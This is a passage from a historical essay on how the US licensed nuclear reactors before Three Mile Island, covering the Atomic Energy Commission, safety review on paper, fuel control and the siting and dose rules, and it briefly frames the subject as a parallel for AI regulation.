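# Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States before any major accident, and the comparison with AI

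## Reactors, their main danger and the bodies that licensed them

Reactor licensing is the process by which a government decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear reactor. In the United States it dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to own reactors if they obtained a federal licence after a safety review. No commercial power reactor was running in the country at the time. The officials who reviewed the first applications had no accidents in the industry to learn from, and the industry itself barely existed for the first few years. Their work was anticipatory review, meaning a safety review that the law requires before first use, in an industry that has not yet had a disaster. Lawmakers now weighing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem.

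### How a reactor makes heat

A nuclear power plant makes steam to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In US plants these are mostly uranium-235. This form makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, so fuel makers raise its share to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, according to *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, a training manual of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed US reactors since 1975. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle, it becomes unstable and splits about four times in five. Each split releases a tiny amount of heat and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction and the power hold steady. Engineers call this state criticality, and it is the normal condition of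 a running reactor.

The fuel consists of ceramic pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. Bundles of these tubes make up the core, which sits inside a pressure vessel. Coolant, which is ordinary water in most US reactors, flows past the tubes and carries off the heat. The water also slows the neutrons, and uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones. Hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, which reduces the power, so a water-cooled reactor partly regulates itself. Operators lower the power by pushing control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core, and raise it by pulling them out. In an emergency, the protection system drives all the rods in within two to four seconds, which engineers call a scram.

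### Why the fuel can melt after shutdown

A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, build up in the fuel while the reactor runs, and inserting the control rods does not stop their decay. This decay heat starts at roughly 7 per cent of the reactor's previous operating power, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 thermal megawatts still produces about 70 just after shutdown. (Thermal megawatts measure the heat a reactor makes. The electricity it delivers is only a third or a quarter of that.) Within a day the figure falls below 1 per cent. But as Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, points out, 1 per cent of a large plant's 3,000 thermal megawatts is still 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second, which must be continually replaced.

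At full power the center of a fuel pellet is at about 1,700°F (930°C), far below the roughly 5,200°F (2,870°C) at which the ceramic melts. The cladding has a smaller margin, since it normally runs at about 650°F (340°C) and temperatures above 1,800°F (980°C) can damage it. Both margins depend on coolant reaching the fuel. If a large pipe breaks and the emergency pumps fail to replace the lost water, decay heat raises the temperature until the cladding fails and then the fuel melts, which is called a meltdown. The main danger to people outside the plant is the escape of fission products, because ordinary power-plant fuel contains far too little uranium-235 to explode like a bomb.

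Three barriers guard against that escape: the pellets with their cladding, the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment, a strong and nearly gastight building around the whole reactor. In the early years, reactor experts trusted the containment to hold even if the core melted through its vessel. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how that trust weakened as reactors grew. Bigger cores produced more decay heat, and the manufacturers did not enlarge their containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 a government task force concluded that a melted core could break through the containment if the emergency cooling failed. From then on, protecting the public depended much more on preventing a meltdown.

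The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, followed most of this course. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* traces it to a failure at about 4 a.m. in the non-nuclear part of the plant, after which the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped through it as steam, but control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. No instrument showed the water level in the vessel, because the vessel was always full during normal operation. The operators assumed that water still covered the core and cut back the emergency cooling. Over several hours, decay heat melted about half the core. The containment held, and according to Walker and Wellock, fewer than 20 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 escaped from the plant, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

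### The three bodies

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a federal agency led by five commissioners whom the president appointed. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) lists the production of weapons material and nuclear weapons as its principal functions under the 1946 Act. The 1954 Act also required it to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from the hazards of commercial reactors.

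The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of House and Senate members, oversaw the AEC from 1946. Joint committees normally cannot report legislation, according to the National Archives' *Records of Joint Committees of the U.S. Congress*, but this one wrote atomic law. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) credits it with taking the lead in drafting the 1954 Act. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* counts it among the most powerful committees in congressional history, a position it owed more to personalities and circumstances than to any original design.

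The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, or Safeguards Committee, was a part-time panel of outside experts. The AEC formed it in July 1953 by merging two older groups, one concerned with the hazards of reactors and the other with where to put them. It could advise but could not grant or refuse a licence.

A company needed a construction permit before it built a reactor and an operating licence before it loaded fuel. The AEC's staff and the Safeguards Committee each reviewed the application, and in the early years the five commissioners then decided. None of the three bodies was neutral. The AEC had orders to encourage the industry, and the Democratic majority on the Joint Committee complained that the AEC was developing reactors too slowly.

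### What "before any major accident" means

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The first Atomic Energy Act keeps reactors and their fuel in government hands and creates the AEC and the Joint Committee. |
| 1954 | A new Act lets private companies own reactors under federal licence. |
| 1957 | Amendments promise government money for accident claims above the insured amount, put the Safeguards Committee into law and require public hearings. |
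| 1962 | Further amendments provide for three-member licensing boards to hold the hearings. |
| 1971 | The AEC issues general written design criteria for power plants. |
| 1975 | The NRC takes over licensing from the AEC. |
| 1979 | Half the core melts at Three Mile Island. |

"Before any major accident" here means the period from the 1954 Act until 28 March 1979, during which no accident at a US commercial power plant harmed the public. Other reactors did have serious accidents in those years. A British military reactor caught fire in 1957 and contaminated the farmland around it, and an accident at a small US Army reactor killed its three operators in 1961.

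Commercial plants also had trouble. Some fuel melted in a breeder reactor near Detroit in 1966. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Neither event harmed anyone outside the plant, so both fall within the period before any major accident.

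The sensible place to end the period is 1979, although on a strict reading Three Mile Island does not end it either. The roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on anyone's health. But the accident was the most serious at any US commercial plant, and the NRC's *History* says that it moved the safety debate "from the hypothetical to reality". Regulators and industry had never called such an accident impossible, but they had thought it so unlikely as to be, in Walker and Wellock's phrase, "nearly incredible".

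### Judging safety without a record of accidents

The physicist Edward Teller chaired the Reactor Safeguard Committee, one of the two groups that later merged, from 1947 to 1953, when reactor safety had to be judged before anything had gone wrong in the industry. Other industries had learned safety by trial and error, but Teller thought this intolerable for reactors, so "the trials had to be on paper". Mazuzan and Walker quote his reasoning that a mistake in building a car might kill up to ten people and a mistake in an aeroplane's safety devices 150, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

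The first engineer on Teller's committee disagreed. He told Teller that safeguards should be based on actual experience, and that nobody could establish them yet because the machines were so new. He resigned after the first meeting, citing the pressure of other duties.

Both men had a point. Regulators could not have learned from serious accidents until some had happened. But a review on paper covers only the failures that someone thinks of, and for years the AEC and then the NRC assumed that a core would most likely lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, the coolant escaped through a stuck valve, and the operators' errors made the loss far worse.

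It would take many years of safe operation to show that reactor disasters were rare. By 1962 six sizeable power reactors had started up. Suppose that each had run for three years without a disaster, for a total of eighteen reactor-years. If the true rate had been one disaster in every six reactor-years, which nobody would have tolerated, the expected number of disasters would have been three, and the chance of having none would still have been about 5 per cent (*e*⁻³). Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years with the same confidence takes about 30,000 reactor-years without a disaster, or a hundred reactors running for 300 years.

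The AEC had reactors of its own to learn from. Holl and colleagues describe a small experimental breeder in Idaho that produced electricity in December 1951, a materials-testing reactor that started up there in March 1952, and a prototype submarine reactor that passed its tests a year later. The safety record of its experimental reactors gave the agency confidence, but it was weaker evidence about large plants that private companies would run for decades, some of them near cities. In the mid-1950s the AEC still lacked firm answers about how radiation changes reactor materials, how long steel lasts under stress inside a reactor, how water reacts with uranium and other metals there, and how to limit people's exposure after a large accident.

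Operating experience then fell further behind reactor design. Through most of the 1960s, it came from plants of 200 electric megawatts or less, while manufacturers were selling designs of 500, then 800, then 1,000. The 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey was ordered in 1963 and began operating in 1969. Between those years, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, by Walker and Wellock's count.

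C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the Safeguards Committee, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Those judging could draw on calculations, estimates of how bad a catastrophe might be, the amount of cover insurers would sell, experiments, accidents at other kinds of reactor, expert opinion, testimony at public hearings, public attitudes and, as licences accumulated, their own earlier decisions.

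## How a weapons monopoly became a licensing system

Companies accepted such judgements because they had no other way to get a reactor. When the first utilities applied in 1955, the federal government owned almost every reactor in the country, all of the enriched fuel and most of the technical data, having acquired them to make bombs.

### What the 1946 Act kept in government hands

Congress took almost a year after Hiroshima to decide who should run the wartime bomb project, arguing mostly over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. Few people disputed the government's monopoly. Mazuzan and Walker note the irony that some of its supporters were among the most conservative members of Congress, who had fought big government all their careers.

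The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC title to all "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which the later law renamed special nuclear material. Nobody else could own a plant that produced it, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. In theory a company could get a licence to use atomic energy commercially, but only after the AEC had reported on the likely social, economic and international effects and Congress had been given ninety days in session to consider the report. Even then, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. That clause alone ruled out an ordinary private power station, because most of the uranium in its fuel is uranium-238, some of which absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium.

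Data on atomic energy was secret by default. "Restricted data" included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. An engineer's own calculations for a power reactor could therefore be secret as soon as he made them. Contractors and licensees could not give an employee access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on his "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had cleared him. Anyone who passed on the data in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

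The Act also contained a safety rule in its section on distributing fissionable material. Congress forbade the AEC to supply the material to anyone not equipped to observe the agency's safety standards, and ordered it to take the material back from anyone who ignored them.

Private firms worked inside the monopoly from the beginning. The AEC kept the wartime practice of hiring contractors, so General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the plants, but many of the people who knew how to operate them worked for companies or universities.

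### The North Carolina State reactor

The 1946 Act's safety rule mattered most when a college asked for fuel. Clifford Beck, a physicist who had worked on the bomb project, moved to North Carolina State College in 1949 and started a project to build a reactor on campus. The Act did not require a licence for a small research reactor, so the AEC could not stop the reactor by refusing one. But the AEC owned the enriched uranium that the reactor needed to run.

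According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, Teller's Reactor Safeguard Committee asked the college for a hazards summary report, the applicant's written account of the reactor, its site, possible accidents and safeguards. The committee asked about a runaway (a sudden surge in the chain reaction), a large release of radioactivity through fire, sabotage or an earthquake, and leaks and accidental exposures in everyday use. The college proposed a "water boiler", a reactor with its fuel dissolved in water. The chain reaction weakens sharply as the solution heats up, which greatly limits any runaway, and people at the time thought the design "student-proof". The college added interlocks and a shield of extremely dense concrete to discourage sabotage.

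The college could not commit its money without early approval, but it did not yet have a complete design to submit. The AEC therefore split its decision in two. Once the college had settled the most important safety questions in the design, the AEC signed a contract to supply enriched fuel and construction could begin. The AEC held the fuel back until the college had answered every remaining safety question and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor went critical in September 1953, almost a year before Congress passed a law requiring this kind of review.

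The case is good evidence that whoever owns the fuel can enforce a safety review without a licensing law. It is weaker evidence about how the AEC would treat a power company, because the reactor was small, the college was cooperative, and refusing fuel would have cost far less than leaving a finished power station idle. By the end of 1956, Beck had agreed to lead the AEC branch that evaluated reactor hazards.

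### Why Congress let companies in

Industry had been asking for access for several years. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company offered to have the company build reactors at its own expense and sell the electricity to customers and the plutonium to the government. The AEC responded in 1951 with a programme that gave company engineers security clearances so they could study its reactor data. David Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as the AEC's first chairman, complained in *Collier's* that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state".

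Mazuzan and Walker write that the country would not need nuclear electricity for at least a generation, and they trace the urgency of developing it to foreign policy. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would be first to offer the world peaceful atomic power, and one commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". Holl and colleagues report that the National Security Council made economically competitive nuclear power a national goal in March 1953. In February 1954, President Eisenhower asked Congress to open the field to private companies under what he called "minimum safety and security regulations".

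The AEC sent the Joint Committee two draft bills, but the committee's chairman, Sterling Cole, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the president too much unrestricted authority. The committee wrote its own legislation instead. Its counsel, George Norris Jr., modeled the licensing provisions on those of the Communications Act of 1934, which regulates broadcasting, and copied them almost word for word.

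### Licences under the 1954 Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made it a crime to build, own or operate a reactor without an AEC licence, and set up two classes of licence named after the sections that created them. Class 103 licences were for commercial plants, and the AEC could issue them only after finding in writing that the type of reactor had become "of practical value" for industry. Class 104 licences covered medical reactors, research reactors and plants meant to demonstrate that practical value.

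The AEC and the Joint Committee took "practical value" to mean that a reactor could compete on cost with other sources of energy. No reactor could, so every early power plant received a class 104 licence, regardless of size. For class 104, Congress instructed the AEC to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation it needed to protect national security and public health and safety. Class 104 applicants also avoided the antitrust review that the Attorney General had to conduct for each class 103 licence.

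Even under the minimum regulation instruction, the AEC had to refuse a licence in either class that it judged "inimical" to public health and safety. But Congress never specified how safe a reactor had to be, and neither did the AEC's first rules, in 1955. They required "reasonable assurance" that the applicant would comply with the regulations. In practice, the AEC's reviewers decided what the minimum was.

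The two steps, construction permit and operating licence, came from the broadcasting law. The permit set an earliest and a latest date for finishing the work. Once the plant was complete, the AEC had to find that it matched the application and would operate within the law. Under the Act, if nobody showed good cause to refuse, the AEC "shall thereupon issue a license". This arrangement suits a radio station, whose design is settled before construction starts. Reactor designs were still changing during construction, so the AEC let companies build on a conditional permit while they worked out the missing technical information. In 1956, General Manager Kenneth Fields expected to issue such permits for all the demonstration power reactors. The rule assumed that any open safety question would be answered by the time the plant was ready to run. That assumption was central to the later dispute over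 the Detroit breeder reactor.

The government kept ownership of the fuel. The AEC had argued against this because it seemed impractical to let companies own reactors but not the fuel, and most of industry agreed. The Joint Committee insisted because it sensed that Congress would never let private owners hold enough material to make weapons. Companies would borrow their fuel on terms that included the AEC's safety standards. If the AEC revoked a licence, it could take the fuel back at once. In a case of extreme importance to safety or defence, it could also seize the fuel, or enter the plant and run it, before the usual legal procedures.

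Congress loosened the secrecy rules somewhat. The Civil Service Commission took over most background checks from the FBI, and the AEC had to review restricted data continuously for anything it could release. The definition of restricted data stayed nearly the same.

### One agency to promote and regulate

Members of the Joint Committee had considered creating two agencies, one to develop reactors and another to regulate them. Mazuzan and Walker give two reasons why the members decided against it. Trained people were scarce, and two agencies would have competed for them. The technology was also so new that separate agencies might have worked at cross-purposes and held up the industry. The members considered a possible conflict of interest minor compared with these problems.

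Both reasons were plausible in 1954. But the shortage of experts justified sharing staff for only a few years, and the Act set no date or condition for separating the two jobs. The conflict between them was visible by 1955, when Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues that the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In February of that year, the general manager, Kenneth Nichols, described the aim of the new rules as "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible".

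In 1955 Harold Price, the AEC lawyer who led the writing of the first regulations, set up a Division of Civilian Application both to license reactors and to encourage companies to build them. One of its branches drafted regulations and helped firms that wanted to enter the business. A separate division, which developed reactors, was responsible for safety research. Price's reviewers could ask it for information but had no control over what it studied.

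### How much the monopoly helped

The monopoly could have made prior review possible through the ban on unlicensed reactors, the supply of fuel, the control of secret data and the employment of experts, though some of these mattered more than others.

The ban applied to every company, even those that wanted nothing else from the government. Consolidated Edison of New York disliked federal involvement and built its Indian Point plant on the Hudson River without a subsidy, but it still needed a construction permit, which it received in May 1956. Such a ban does not require a monopoly. Broadcasters needed licences under the 1934 law, and Price's staff modelled the rule for reactor operators on the licensing of aircraft pilots. The monopoly's contribution was probably the timing of the ban. Congress imposed it when no company yet owned a power reactor, so no existing plant had to be exempted,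 shut down or rebuilt.

Fuel gave the AEC a more physical kind of control, as the college in North Carolina had found. After 1954 a power company applied for its fuel and reactor licence together, and was allowed to hold the fuel only when it got its operating licence. But the AEC set aside fuel for the whole life of a plant, up to forty years, because it did not expect anyone to invest without a guaranteed supply. The company then counted on that fuel for years while the plant was being built.

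Some evidence suggests that the AEC saw fuel mainly as a valuable and dangerous commodity. The first draft of its fuel regulations included detailed rules for guarding and accounting for it. Price removed them, arguing that companies would look after something "more valuable than gold" out of self-interest. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, objected that an enemy could secretly collect enough fuel for a weapon. He did not raise reactor accidents, and the commissioners approved the looser version.

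Because the AEC controlled secret data, it usually knew about a project long before the formal application. Companies needed clearances to study the technology, and their engineers then had long informal meetings with AEC staff, who pointed out unsolved problems and passed on recent laboratory results. But Congress had written the secrecy rules to protect information about bombs, and controlling data could not fill the gaps in what anyone knew about reactor safety.

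The advantage in expertise was the weakest of the four. The AEC paid for most reactor research, but contractors did much of it, and by 1955 General Electric and Westinghouse had learned enough on government projects to design plants for sale. The AEC's own reviewing staff, the hazards group, had only a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries when it joined Price's division that year. Within a year it had fourteen professionals, some recruited from industry and universities. The AEC relied on the part-time members of the Safeguards Committee for difficult questions.

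The AEC chose not to license cyclotrons and other particle accelerators, although they can produce small amounts of special nuclear material. Price's staff considered covering them but set the threshold at 100 grams a year, which left them out. One of their reasons was that the United States had no monopoly on the knowledge needed to build accelerators. This fits the idea that federal licensing followed the monopoly. But the staff also pointed out that accelerators made negligible amounts of bomb material and that trained researchers already ran them, so it is unclear how much the lack of a monopoly mattered apart from the smaller danger.

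### Relaxing a monopoly to build an industry

The 1954 Act can also be read as a measure that relaxed a monopoly so that an industry could grow, with safety review attached because the government could hardly leave it out. Much of the record supports this reading. Cole told the House that the bill's main purpose was to give the new industry a start in law. Holl and colleagues describe more than six months of bitter debate in Congress, including one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, but the fight was over whether private utilities would profit from technology that taxpayers had paid for. In its 1953 policy, the National Security Council expected state authorities to take on more of the responsibility for reactor safety.

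Congress said little about the hazards. The House and Senate reports on the bill said that there was little experience with the dangers of atomic plants in 1946, but that by 1954 it was "evident" that wider participation need not endanger the public. The experience gained in between came from the government's own reactors.

Legal permission attracted few companies, because nuclear electricity was sure to cost more than electricity from coal for some years. The AEC therefore announced a Power Demonstration Reactor Program in January 1955. Its control of fuel already gave it power over applicants, and it now also used fuel to subsidize them, by offering to waive its loan charges for seven years. It also offered to do some research for free in its own laboratories and to pay a fixed sum towards other research.

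| Round | What the AEC wanted | Plants that resulted |
|---|---|---|
| First, January 1955 | Large prototypes, with companies carrying most of the financial risk | Yankee in Massachusetts, Hallam in Nebraska (with the reactor under AEC ownership) and the Detroit breeder |
| Second, September 1955 | Small plants of 5 to 40 electric megawatts, with the AEC owning the reactor | Elk River in Minnesota and Piqua in Ohio |
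| Third, January 1957 | Advanced designs, on terms like those of the first round | Plants in South Carolina, Michigan, South Dakota and Pennsylvania |
| Modified third, August 1962 | Large plants of proven design | Ordinary-water reactors had become the industry's standard by the programme's end in 1963 |

A board drawn from the reactor development division chose among the first proposals. Mazuzan and Walker list the board's five criteria: the contribution to competitive nuclear power, the cost to the AEC, the financial risk the company would bear, the company's competence and responsibility, and its assurances that it would not abandon the project. Safety was not a separate criterion. The licensing staff and the Safeguards Committee examined safety later, after the AEC had chosen to support the plant.

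Congress sometimes wanted stricter safety rules than the AEC did, so safety was more than an add-on to the bill. Strauss told the Joint Committee in May 1954 that licensing individual reactor operators would be a burden and that plant managers should answer for their own staff. Representative Carl Hinshaw and Senator John Bricker disagreed, and the requirement stayed in the bill. Bricker argued that one wrong lever could affect a whole community. In April 1955 Strauss still hoped to have the requirement repealed. Price talked him out of it, arguing in part that the rule would immediately affect only four people in the country, the operators at North Carolina State.

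Safety review was also older than the Act. The AEC had been submitting its own reactors to Teller's committee for review since 1947 and had asked for written hazards reports since 1951, when it had no private industry to promote. Promotion did not always conflict with caution, because people in the field knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry or set it back by many years. The Act's main purpose was to create an industry, as its sponsors said, but the review that companies had to pass came mostly from the AEC's practice with its own reactors. The Act extended that practice to private owners and told the AEC to keep the burden light.

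### Private fuel from 1964

The federal government kept ownership of reactor fuel for the first ten years of the new system. In August 1964 Congress passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which allowed companies to own their fuel and set a timetable for ending the government's leases by mid-1973. Owners still needed an AEC licence to possess the fuel, and the AEC still owned the country's only large-scale uranium enrichment plants.

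Licensing continued after the change, with the same two steps and the same reviewers. By then the AEC no longer needed to own the fuel, because the ban on unlicensed reactors was enough to make companies apply for licenses. Ownership had mattered more in 1953, when a college wanted to start a reactor and fuel was the only thing the law let the AEC withhold.

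## Safety analysis on paper and the distance from cities

The AEC's questions to the college in North Carolina came from a method that Teller's committee had used on the government's own reactors since 1947. In what Teller called a "simple procedure", the committee asked designers to imagine the worst accident their reactor could have and to add equipment guaranteeing that it could not happen. The members then tried to think of a worse one. If they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. Mazuzan and Walker describe this as the first attempt in any major industry to foresee and prevent its disasters.

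The method required designers to satisfy readers who were looking for mistakes. The committee had almost no operating experience to use instead, so it continued with the method after an engineer resigned over that point.

Some of Teller's friends, impatient for progress, called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The commissioners valued its frankness but decided for themselves how to weigh safety against the rest of the AEC's programme. In the autumn of 1950 they set up a second group, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to consider the population, property values, water and earthquake risk around proposed sites. The two groups' work overlapped, because the distance a reactor needs from a town depends on what could escape from it, and this led them to be merged in 1953. The new Safeguards Committee met much more often, holding seven full meetings between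 the spring of 1954 and April 1955, compared with twenty in the six years before the merger.

### What the reviewers imagined

*The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for a 1955 conference in Geneva, described the accidents that worried the committee. One was a runaway chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons in a large reactor of the ordinary kind lasts about a thousandth of a second. If the controls slip so far that each generation is 1 per cent larger than the last, even without the small share of neutrons that fission products release late, the power multiplies by *e* (about 2.7) every tenth of a second, and by 1,000 in seven-tenths of a second. The three men did not expect a blast like a bomb's, because the heat would wreck the core and stop the chain reaction. A core could also melt from decay heat if its cooling failed. In either case, hot metal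 might react with water or air and release more energy than the runaway.

A day after shutdown, the fission products in a reactor of 250 thermal megawatts would still be as radioactive as 300 tons of radium. McCullough and colleagues warned that even if nobody died in an accident, "it may nevertheless be necessary to evacuate a large city". They considered it a moral obligation to protect a reactor's neighbours, who, unlike its workers, had not chosen to take the risk.

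The reviewers accepted that no reactor could be perfectly safe and aimed for "an acceptable calculated risk", but they could calculate only the harm an accident would do, not how likely one was. As Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Teller's committee was worried about the Hanford reactors in 1950 and said that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would settle its concerns. General Electric, which ran Hanford, was confident in its estimates of the harm but had too little operating experience and computing power to work out the probability.

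### The hazards summary report

Designers put their analysis into the hazards summary report, which the AEC usually required before deciding whether they could build at a given site. They had to describe the reactor, its safety mechanisms, its operating plan, and the arrangements for processing fission products and disposing of radioactive waste. They listed every feature they knew to be potentially hazardous, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their assessment of it, and explained what they had done to reduce the danger. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material would escape if something failed anyway, and what damage it would do.

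The site needed as much attention as the reactor. The AEC wanted to know where spilled liquid would drain, what earthquakes of various strengths would do, and how the weather would affect people and industry nearby. Designers also reported where people lived and listed the vital factories, military installations and public services within range of an accident.

*Hazards Summary Report for the Battelle Research Reactor*, by Chastain, Redmond and colleagues, followed this pattern for a reactor that the Battelle Memorial Institute wanted to build. It analysed a "maximum credible accident" and a more severe "maximum hypothetical accident". It estimated the radiation people would receive from the passing radioactive cloud, from material that rain washed out of the cloud, and from breathing the cloud in. The hazard calculations took up six pages and the "catastrophe plan" took up one. Appendices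 covered weather, earthquakes, geology and water.

The AEC's staff read each report and sent it to the committee, which could decide without a formal meeting if the reactor raised no new issues. For a new type of reactor, the members questioned the staff and the designers in person. Power reactors were harder to review this way because their designs were still changing when the companies applied.

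### The square-root rule

By 1948 Teller's committee also had a rule of thumb for the land around a reactor that its owner had to control, which the AEC's report WASH-3 set out in 1950:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

Here *R* is the radius in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The early government reactors had no containment, so the committee assumed that half the fission products escaped into the open air. It allowed for the weather and for the time people needed to leave. Someone at the edge of the controlled land would still receive 300 roentgens over the whole body, an extremely severe dose. (For this purpose a roentgen is about the same as a rem, which is 1,000 millirem.)

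A reactor of 10 thermal megawatts, or 10,000 kilowatts, needed a radius of one mile. The Dresden plant in Illinois, at 630 thermal megawatts, would have needed 0.01 × √630,000, or 7.9 miles. A plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, the size that became common later, would have needed 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles. A circle of that radius covers about 940 square miles, nearly the land area of Rhode Island.

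The hazard area, as the committee called it, began where the controlled land ended. People could live in it, but the committee wanted no large or industrially important towns there. It gave no formula for the outer limit, because the danger in each direction depended on the local weather, ground and water.

### Containment in place of distance

Utilities wanted their plants close to the cities they served, because long transmission lines cost money. Engineers made this possible by enclosing the reactor. General Electric set the precedent at West Milton, New York, where it put a submarine reactor inside a large steel shell, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy. Soon afterwards, the AEC's Argonne laboratory near Chicago housed a research reactor in a gastight concrete building. From then on, almost every power reactor American companies designed had a containment, apart from some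 gas-cooled reactors and a few remote experimental plants.

General Manager Fields told the Joint Committee in 1956 that "safe containment" would probably replace or supplement the principle of isolation. Commissioner Libby explained the policy to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper a few weeks later. The AEC could accept a site near a dense population if the containment would prevent the release of any significant amount of radioactive material. Reactors would still be a "reasonable distance" from large cities, as judged by the AEC's reviewers. Consolidated Edison's Indian Point plant, 24 miles from New York City, had a double containment and an exclusion distance of 0.3 miles, compared with the 7.6 miles that the square-root rule would have required.

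The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no fixed rule for how much containment could make up for a lack of distance. In 1958 a rural cooperative proposed a 58-megawatt (thermal) reactor beside the small town of Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant estimated that someone who stayed at the site boundary in the path of the radioactive cloud for eight hours after a meltdown could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid, a gland in the neck where iodine collects. Clifford Beck of the AEC's hazards staff said later that year that he would worry about anything over 200 rem. The staff and the Safeguards Committee agreed that accepting 4,800 might imply a standard that was "much too high". They still recommended the site, on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and the applicant acquired more land.

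The commissioners then asked how the Safeguards Committee had judged earlier sites. One member pointed out that the committee had always assumed the worst credible accident would happen and had never analysed how likely it was.

In May 1959 the AEC proposed written distance requirements: a quarter of a mile around small reactors, half to three-quarters of a mile around large ones, and 10 to 20 miles between large reactors and large cities. Utilities and manufacturers objected that the numbers would stick in the public's mind. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked whether Dresden counted as large, since it would be small compared with a 500-megawatt plant. The AEC withdrew the proposal. Then its staff informally turned down a site for a small reactor at Jamestown, New York, and city officials complained that the requirements had changed since they first discussed the project. The Joint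 Committee began pressing for rules.

### The maximum credible accident

Any rule on distance from cities had to assume an accident of a particular size. A reactor would have to be hundreds of miles from any city if AEC reviewers planned for the worst accident they could conceive, with every barrier failing, but any site would do if they trusted the safety equipment to prevent such an accident. They compromised on the maximum credible accident, which *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) defines as an accident whose potential hazard no other believable accident would exceed during the plant's lifetime. In practice, reviewers looked for the single equipment failure or operating error that would release the most fission products.

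For water-cooled reactors, the reviewers evaluated sites by assuming the complete break of a major pipe, an accident they thought very unlikely. In this accident, the coolant flashes into steam, the fuel melts, and part of the fission products escape into the containment, which stays intact.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved its siting rule, 10 CFR 100, in March 1962. The text is attached to the commission's *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962). The rule required applicants to assume a major release inside the containment and calculate three distances.

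| Distance | Who could live there | How the applicant set it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion area | Normally nobody | A person at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine |
| Low population zone | Few enough people to evacuate or shelter in time | A person at its outer edge while the whole cloud passed would receive no more than the same doses |
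| Population centre distance | A town of more than about 25,000 could begin here | At least 1⅓ times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone, and possibly more for a very large city |

The whole-body figure of 25 rem matched the emergency dose that a radiation worker could receive once in a lifetime. The thyroid figure of 300 rem had no such basis, and Mazuzan and Walker call it "completely arbitrary". J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued for 150 rem, because the standards bodies set the thyroid limit for workers at six times the whole-body limit. The AEC kept 300 rem and stated in a footnote that neither figure was an acceptable emergency dose for the public, and that both were only reference values for evaluating sites.

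### From a melted core to a distance in miles

The rule left the arithmetic to a separate AEC document, TID-14844, by DiNunno and colleagues. Their calculation for a water-cooled reactor goes as follows.

1. The melted core releases into the containment all of its noble gases (such as xenon), half of its halogens (chiefly iodine) and 1 per cent of its solid fission products. Together these carry about 15 per cent of the radioactivity.
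2. Half of the released iodine sticks to surfaces. The other half, a quarter of what the core held, stays in the air.
3. The containment leaks 0.1 per cent of its contents per day.
4. A wind of one metre per second carries the leak in one unchanging direction, in weather that disperses it poorly.
5. A person directly under the centre of the cloud breathes in the iodine.

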